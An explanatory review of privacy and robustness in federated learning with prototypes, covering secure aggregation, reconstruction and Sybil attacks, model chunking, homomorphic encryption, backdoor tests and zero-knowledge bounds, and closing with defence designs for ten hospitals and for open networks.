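Secure aggregation hides the individual contributions but keeps their total exact. Suppose three clinics hold the values 3, 5 and 10. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one clinic adds to its value and the other subtracts. The first and second clinics agree on 40, the first and third on 7, and the second and third on 20. These secret numbers cancel when the three masked values are added, leaving the correct total of 18.

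| Clinic | Value | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | +40, +7 | 50 |
| Second | 5 | −40, +20 | −15 |
| Third | 10 | −7, −20 | −17 |
| Total | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The server can compute the total, 18, but not what each clinic contributed. Real protocols use numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. They also need a way to recover when a clinic disconnects, because its masks no longer cancel.

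For prototypes, each contributor can mask its example count and its prototype multiplied by that count. Dividing the sum of the multiplied prototypes by the total count gives the usual weighted mean. A contributor with no examples of a class can send masked zeros, which hides that it lacks the class. But if only one clinic treats a rare illness, the mean for that class is that clinic's own prototype.

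Secure aggregation also reduces the noise needed for differential privacy. If 20 clinics with 100 examples each add noise to prototypes that others can see individually, the noise in their average has a length of about 0.49. If recipients see only the average, replacing one example moves it by at most $2C/2000$, and noise with a length of 0.11 gives the same guarantee. With 1,000 clinics, noise with a length of 0.22 would protect any one clinic's entire dataset. However, secure aggregation prevents anyone from inspecting individual vectors for signs of an attack.

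### What several sums can reveal

Two secure sums may together reveal a value that neither reveals alone. If a server learns the total for all three clinics (18) and later the total without the third (8), it can subtract to find the third clinic's value, 10. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both groups could meet it.

Without a server, each peer adds up its own neighbours' values, so the sums routinely overlap. Suppose three colluding peers learn that the first and second clinics' values add up to 8, the first and third to 13, and the second and third to 15. They can calculate the first clinic's value as (8 + 13 − 15) / 2 = 3, then subtract it from the first two sums to get the other values, 5 and 10. They can do this while following the protocol and without breaking any cryptography.

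Dekker and colleagues simulated three colluding peers who had 15 honest neighbours between them. In 11.0% of random networks, the attackers could calculate at least one neighbour's exact value if the values stayed the same. When neighbours kept updating their values, the attackers still succeeded in these vulnerable networks, after an average of 8.8 sums each. The attack needs at least one value that appears unchanged in several sums. This would be easy with prototypes from a fixed encoder, but harder if the encoder were retrained between sums.

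The risk depends on loops in the network. Dekker and colleagues prove that if the shortest loop, or cycle, has $2k$ links, exact reconstruction takes at least $k$ attackers. In the three-clinic example, attackers and clinics alternate around a loop of six links, and three attackers are just enough. Without the third attacker, the loop becomes a chain. The other two know only that the first and second clinics' values add up to 8 and the first and third clinics' values add up to 13, and infinitely many sets of values fit those sums.

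In a network without cycles, attackers cannot reconstruct a vector exactly, however many there are. Every attacker's sum includes at least two honest peers, so any combination of these sums links honest peers into one or more trees, each with at least two leaves. The honest peer at a leaf appears in only one attacker's sums. No other attacker's sum can cancel its value, so at least two unknown values always remain in the combination.

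This argument, like the theorem, assumes that no attacker has exactly one honest neighbour. But in any network without cycles, some peers have only one neighbour, so the "sum" they receive is that neighbour's vector. The system would have to stop those peers from requesting sums. The theorem also covers only exact recovery by honest-but-curious peers with no outside knowledge. An attacker who already knows one value, or can estimate it from an earlier round, may be able to work out others.

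Removing cycles also means that the network splits when one peer in the middle disconnects. Dekker and colleagues found that peers needed more rounds to agree on an average when the shortest cycle was longer, though networks with more connections needed fewer rounds than sparse ones.

### Sending a vector in pieces

*Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) describes Shatter, a system for peers that exchange model weights. Each peer runs several virtual nodes, which act as separate members of the network, and splits its model into one piece per virtual node. Each virtual node sends its piece to other peers' virtual nodes. Those nodes forward the piece to the peers that run them, and each peer averages the pieces it receives into its own model. The connections between virtual nodes change at random every round.

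A recipient therefore gets only part of a model and doesn't know whose it is. All the pieces still reach someone, so the network loses no information. Biswas and colleagues show that the choice of pieces matters. They let 100 peers attack one another's updates, each computed from 16 photographs. The attackers could still reconstruct revealing images when peers sent only the eighth of the update with the largest changes, but the reconstructions were too blurred to interpret when peers sent a random eighth.

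Biswas and colleagues report that Shatter, with 16 virtual nodes per peer, made it infeasible to invert gradients, infer membership or link an update to its owner. They also report better accuracy than ordinary decentralised learning and an increase in traffic that they call manageable. They assume that all members have verified identities and do not collude, and they exclude Sybil attacks. Colluding recipients could pool the pieces they receive.

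Peers could average prototypes in pieces, because averaging works on each coordinate separately. This method won't work for a search index or for the label holder in vertical federated learning, because both need the whole vector at once. Nobody has reported testing it on embeddings.

FedProto's prototypes for handwritten digits have only 50 numbers. If one were split among 16 virtual nodes, each would send three or four numbers, and the addressing information in each message could take more space than the numbers. Even a piece that small might reveal a sensitive attribute. Tsai and colleagues found that related words, such as the names of countries, affect many of the same few coordinates of a text embedding, so a recipient who happened to get those coordinates might not need the rest of the vector.

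### Who holds the key

Ordinary encryption protects a vector on its way to a neighbour, but the neighbour has to decrypt the vector to use it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted vectors without reading them. Whoever holds the decryption key can read the total and any single contribution they obtain. If all contributors share the same key, one of them could work with the server to read everyone else's vectors. Splitting the key among several parties prevents this as long as enough of them refuse to decrypt individual contributions.

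Contributors could also apply the same secret rotation to all their embeddings. Rotation preserves lengths, distances and angles, so averaging and search still work, but an outsider can no longer compare the vectors directly with the encoder's output. However, an attacker with enough matching pairs of original and rotated vectors can calculate the rotation, much as *ALGEN* maps one embedding space onto another. A rotation might keep the company that hosts an index from reading its contents, but it gives no protection against a malicious contributor, because every contributor needs to know the secret.

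## Can one system resist poisoning, fake identities and inversion at once?

Researchers designed most of these defences against one kind of attacker, and a defence against one kind can help another. Filters need access to the individual vectors that encryption hides, noise makes false vectors harder to detect, and one attacker can easily create many anonymous accounts. The evidence for these conflicts ranges from proof to argument alone.

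### Where the defences collide

Nobody can compute a median from a sum alone. If three contributors send 1, 1 and 10, the total is 12 and the median is 1. If they send 4, 4 and 4, the total is still 12 but the median is 4. A server that sees only the total cannot distinguish the two cases. The same problem affects every rule that compares individual vectors. This limit applies only to systems that reveal nothing but the sum. A protocol can instead run such a rule on encrypted vectors, but this requires more computation and new trust assumptions.

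The conflict between noise and filtering has been proved only for the worst case. Robust rules guarantee that the result lies within a certain distance of the honest mean, but that distance is proportional to the spread of the honest vectors, which noise increases. In the earlier calculation, a clinic with 100 examples had to add noise of length 2.2 to a prototype of length at most 1. With two attackers among 20 such clinics, even the best possible guarantee allows an error of about 0.75 from the noise alone. With six attackers, this rises to 1.8. Real attacks might achieve less, since a specialised rule could exploit the known shape of the noise. A trusted server can avoid the problem by filtering first and adding noise to the result, but peers who distrust one another have no such server.

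Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, derives a limit on detection itself. Suppose a peer is as likely to be malicious as honest, and its noisy message reveals at most $\delta$ bits about the vector behind it. The error rate $P_e$ of any detector that examines this message must then satisfy

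$$-P_e\log_2 P_e - (1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e) \ge 1-\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, the detector is wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But $\delta$ covers the whole message, and this lower limit on the error disappears once $\delta$ reaches 1. When the noise is as strong as the signal, a single number can reveal half a bit, so a prototype of 50 numbers can reveal 25 bits. The derivation also assumes that malicious peers add the required noise. It therefore does not prove that private prototypes are hard to filter. The survey *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still lists provably robust protocols, with or without a server, as an open need.

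Palanciyan also measured the conflict in a simulated network of 20 peers, two of them malicious, with no server. The peers trained a small network on MNIST, exchanged information about its weights, and flagged neighbours whose messages lay far from the median. Strong noise caused many false alarms even when nobody attacked. Masks that cancel in a sum also caused many false alarms, because each masked message looks random by itself.

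When the attackers sent random numbers instead of weights, accuracy rose from 53.1% without noise to 92.2% with the strongest noise. The strongest noise also gave 92.2% with no attack and under three of the other four attacks, most likely because the peers had flagged almost all their neighbours and were learning alone. The study is student work on one small network, but its false alarms fit the earlier TorMentor test, in which a strict threshold flagged every contributor that added strong noise.

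Only argument supports the claim that anonymity conflicts with limits on identities. If nobody knows who sent a vector, nobody can compare it with the sender's history, cap the sender's weight or ban the sender. Biswas and colleagues designed Shatter to hide who sent each piece of a model, and they avoid the problem by assuming that members are verified. The two aims are partly compatible. A member could prove cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one, and attach a tag that would repeat if it used the credential twice in a round. That would limit each member to one contribution per round, but the others still couldn't recognise a poisoner who returned in the next round.

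### Backdoors in pieces of a model

Splitting a model into pieces also leaves filters with less to examine. *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, tested backdoors in a simulated network of 16 peers, three of them malicious. Each peer sent a different third of its weights to each of its three neighbours. This setup splits models as Shatter does but leaves out the virtual nodes that hide the sender.

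The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data. Clipping shortens any piece longer than a set limit, and the adaptive version adjusts that limit to each neighbour's recent behaviour. The similarity filter, Sentinel (unrelated to the pipeline system of the same name), rejects pieces that point in an unusual direction.

| Defence | Normal accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 85.1% |
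| Similarity filter | 72.1% | 85.5% |
| Clipping | 57.1% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive clipping | 57.9% | 6.7% |

Adaptive clipping stopped the backdoor here, since about 7% of images carrying the trigger received the attacker's label even without an attack. It was less effective on unevenly distributed data, where the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time and accuracy fell from 63% to 41%.

Clipping reduced accuracy by about as much when nobody attacked. The peers in Donev's system limited each neighbour's piece to a tenth of the length they allowed for their own updates, so they probably learned little from one another. As in Palanciyan's network, part of the protection seems to come from giving up on collaboration.

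Donev did not repeat the tests with whole models, so the results don't show that splitting caused the similarity filter to fail. Biswas and colleagues' peer-reviewed evaluation of Shatter covers three privacy attacks but no backdoors, so it can't confirm or contradict these figures.

### One real user among Sybils

Fake identities can defeat privacy defences as well as filters. In secure aggregation, only the other participants' vectors hide each participant's own. With distributed noise, each participant adds a small share of the noise and relies on the others to add the rest. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, showed how a malicious server can use fake participants to remove both protections without breaking any cryptography.

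The server registers Sybil devices, then picks one real user and fills the rest of the round with Sybils, which send zeros. In the earlier example of three clinics with the values 3, 5 and 10, the secure total was 18. If the server controlled the second and third clinics and had them send zeros, the total would be 3, the first clinic's exact value. The Sybils could also send ordinary-looking values, because the server knows those values and can subtract them from the total.

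The remaining protection is the user's own share of the noise. A user who relied on nobody else would add noise with variance $\sigma^2c^2$ to each number, where $c$ is the maximum length of the gradient and $\sigma$ sets the strength. With $M$ participants, each adds only

$$\frac{\sigma^2c^2}{M-1}$$

With 100 participants, the standard deviation of this share is about a tenth of the full amount, and the Sybils add nothing.

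The server also sends the user specially chosen weights, so that few images activate each neuron. As described earlier, dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient then returns individual images, though here they are noisy. The same image can appear in the gradients of up to 70 of the 1,000 neurons, so the server can group similar results and average them to reduce the noise.

Boenisch and colleagues tested rounds of 50 participants with 20 CIFAR-10 images each. The table shows how many of the target's images they could separate from the others.

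| Genuine participants, including the target | Sybils | Images separated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 45 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 25.0% |
| 40 | 10 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first row, which conflicts with its table. A separated image may also be unrecognisable. The noise was much stronger than the signal on average, and the clearer images came from averaging many copies. Even so, a few genuine participants did not protect the target.

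A large operator could plausibly carry out this attack. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once added 189 Sybil devices to the live training of the company's phone keyboard as an experiment. The operator needs to attack in only a few rounds and can train a useful model in the others.

The failed assumption is that enough participants in every round are honest and independent of the server. Users would need a way to confirm that the other participants are real, and to withdraw if they are not. Proofs that everyone computed their gradients correctly would not be enough, because the server can subtract a Sybil's gradient even when it is correct. A directory of public keys would not help either if the server could register its Sybils there. Taking the choice of participants away from the server would make it harder to surround a chosen user with Sybils. Alternatively, each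 user can add the full amount of noise without relying on anyone else, but this makes the model less accurate.

Removing the server does not by itself ensure that the other participants are genuine. A peer that adds its vector to a secure sum with four neighbours is just as exposed if all four are Sybils. Biscotti, an earlier system, uses a blockchain to select participants whose past updates were close to those of others. Boenisch and colleagues object that an attacker could build a good record and then fail to add noise when its turn came.

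In a system that shares only prototypes, the attacker would get the target's prototype and example count rather than a gradient. The first half of the attack would work the same way, but the image results don't apply.

### Filtering prototypes that nobody can read

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *PPFPL*, try to keep both the filter and the encryption. Their system has two servers, called the Aggregator and the Verifier, and uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each round works as follows:

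1. Each client scales its prototypes to length 1, encrypts them with the Verifier's public key and sends them to the Aggregator, which cannot decrypt them.
2. The Aggregator computes the squared length of each encrypted prototype. The Verifier decrypts only this number and removes any client for which it is not 1.
3. The Aggregator averages the encrypted prototypes of each class and computes how similar each one is to this average.
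4. The Aggregator multiplies the similarity scores and prototypes by secret random numbers. The Verifier decrypts the disguised values, sets the weights, and encrypts everything again with a key that belongs to the clients.
5. The Aggregator removes the disguise from the encrypted prototypes and computes their weighted mean, which the clients decrypt.

A prototype whose cosine similarity to the average is below a threshold, usually 0, gets no weight. Each of the others gets a weight proportional to its similarity. Suppose nine clients send (1, 0) and one sends (−1, 0). The average is (0.8, 0), so the false prototype has a similarity of −1 and gets no weight, and the weighted average is (1, 0). The weights don't depend on example counts, so a client gains nothing by overstating its count.

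The encrypted version does not quite follow this rule. In step 4, the Verifier gives zero weight to the lowest score, assuming it belongs to a prototype below the threshold. Taken literally, this step removes an honest client's weight for a class whenever no prototype falls below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues assume a trusted centre that issues the keys, two servers that follow the protocol and never collude, and a majority of honest clients. They claim that nothing sensitive leaks to either server. The Aggregator has access to encrypted prototypes, the length of their average and the total of the disguised weights. The Verifier has access to squared lengths and to values disguised by multiplication, which cannot hide a coordinate that is zero.

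The shared client key is a more serious weakness, as it is in any system where all contributors hold the same key. By step 5, an Aggregator that secretly ran a single client could read every prototype. The assumptions rule out collusion between the servers but not between a server and a client. PPFPL also has no limit on Sybils, and relies instead on the clients being large, known organisations.

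The tests used 20 simulated clients, and the malicious ones randomly altered either the features or the labels of their training data. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and about three classes per client, PPFPL reached 83.4% accuracy, and the next best method, Krum, reached 62.9%. With about six classes per client, PPFPL's accuracy fell to 74.8%, and the next best, an encrypted system called ShieldFL, reached 69.5%. PPFPL's lead in the first case may be large partly because each client keeps its own model, which has an easier task if it only needs to recognise three classes.

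The filter itself contributed little. With 40% of clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.1% with the filter and 78.0% with neither the filter nor the length check. Accuracy stayed high even with 80% of clients malicious, and it tended to improve at that level when clients gave the shared prototypes less influence, so the attacks were too weak to be a demanding test.

Zhang and colleagues did not test backdoors. The false prototype in the earlier BAPFL example would probably have passed even the strictest threshold they tried, 0.5, because its cosine similarity to the global prototype is more than 0.8.

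Encryption took each client 0.62 seconds per iteration and decryption 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.42 and 1.19 seconds for ShieldFL, which encrypts whole model updates. These times exclude the servers' work on the encrypted vectors.

### Proving that a hidden vector is within bounds

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the Verifier's length check. It lets others check that a hidden value satisfies a rule without seeing the value. The contributor first publishes a commitment, a scrambled version of the value that hides it and prevents the contributor from later substituting a different one.

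To prove that a hidden whole number is between 0 and 15, a contributor commits to four binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. It then proves that the digits, weighted by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the hidden number. The same method can prove that the sum of a vector's squared coordinates, and so its length, is within a limit. The contributor must also prove that the vector it committed to is the one it added to the secure sum. The system could then reject the enormous vectors that ruin a mean while keeping every contributor's vector secret.

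If $f$ of $n$ contributors are malicious and no vector is longer than $C$, they can move the mean by at most

$$\frac{2fC}{n}$$

With $C = 1$ and one attacker among 20 contributors, the limit is 0.1. If that attacker registers nine more identities, the limit rises to 20/29, or about 0.69. A proof about length therefore protects the mean only if something else restricts how many identities an attacker can register.

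Small shifts can also do harm. BAPFL's reflected prototype has the same length as an honest embedding of an image with the trigger, so a proof of length would not exclude it. In a search index, a false vector of length 1 can match a user's question perfectly. Donev's fixed clipping enforced a similar limit without encryption, and the backdoor still succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% without an attack.

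A more ambitious proof could show that the contributor computed its prototype correctly from records it had committed to. Boenisch and colleagues discuss such proofs for gradients. A proof of this kind would prevent a contributor from inventing a vector, but the contributor could still invent the records unless a trusted device, such as a hospital scanner, had signed them.

### Ten hospitals, and a network of strangers

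The table shows which defences suit ten hospitals that know one another and which suit an open network where anyone can register.

| Defence | Ten hospitals | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Works if most of the hospitals that report a class are honest | Fails if one attacker registers enough accounts |
| Secure aggregation | Works if the hospitals check who is taking part | Fails if the other participants are Sybils |
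| Noise | Each hospital adds its own, or they share the task | Each contributor must add the full amount |
| Limit on influence | One vote per hospital | One limit for all strangers together |
| Recomputing vectors from content | Not possible, because the records are private | Possible for public documents |

Both designs below combine parts that researchers have studied separately, so the figures come from the formulas rather than from a test of the whole system.

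The hospitals exchange public keys when they sign their agreement, which rules out Sybils. They all use the same fixed encoder, trained on public data, so their embeddings are comparable and each hospital needs to release each prototype only once. Each hospital averages the embeddings of each patient's scans, so that one patient counts as one example. It then signs its vectors and sends them to the other nine, which compare copies to catch any hospital that sends different versions to different recipients.

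Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients with a common illness, and embeddings have 512 coordinates and a length of at most 1. With $\varepsilon$ just under 1, each hospital adds noise of length 0.22 to its prototype. The median of ten prototypes has noise of about 0.08, compared with 0.07 for the mean, so protecting against up to four false prototypes reduces accuracy very little. The noise does not hide which illnesses each hospital treats.

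For a rarer illness with 100 patients per hospital, the same method leaves noise of about 0.8 in the median, almost as long as the prototype. The hospitals could instead use secure aggregation and each add a share of the noise, which reduces its length in the mean to 0.22. If each adds 29% more than its share, the patients stay protected even when four hospitals add none. But secure aggregation rules out the median, and even with proofs of length, one dishonest hospital could move the mean by 0.2, and two by 0.4. The hospitals must therefore decide for each illness whether they are more worried about false vectors or inversion.

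Strangers should start by sharing information that needs no privacy. In a shared index of public documents, each peer can recompute the vectors and discard the submitted ones. Requiring a deposit or a solved puzzle for each account then limits how many misleading documents an attacker can add. A peer that receives a question's embedding may be able to invert it, so users who want to keep their questions private can download the index and search it on their own machines.

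Private data are harder to share because the full amount of noise would obscure a prototype built from few examples. Only contributors with thousands of examples of a class could send a useful prototype.

A peer can still learn from strangers without knowing how many of them are real. It can give its own prototype 80% of the weight and all strangers together 20%, and clip each stranger's vector to within 0.5 of that prototype. Strangers can then move the result by at most 0.1, however many accounts an attacker creates. With a fixed encoder, the peer can start from its own unchanged prototype every time, so small shifts do not build up.

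The same limit also restricts what the peer can learn from honest strangers, and an attacker with enough accounts can outweigh them completely. A peer with no examples of a class has no prototype of its own for that class, so it would have to get one from someone it already trusts.
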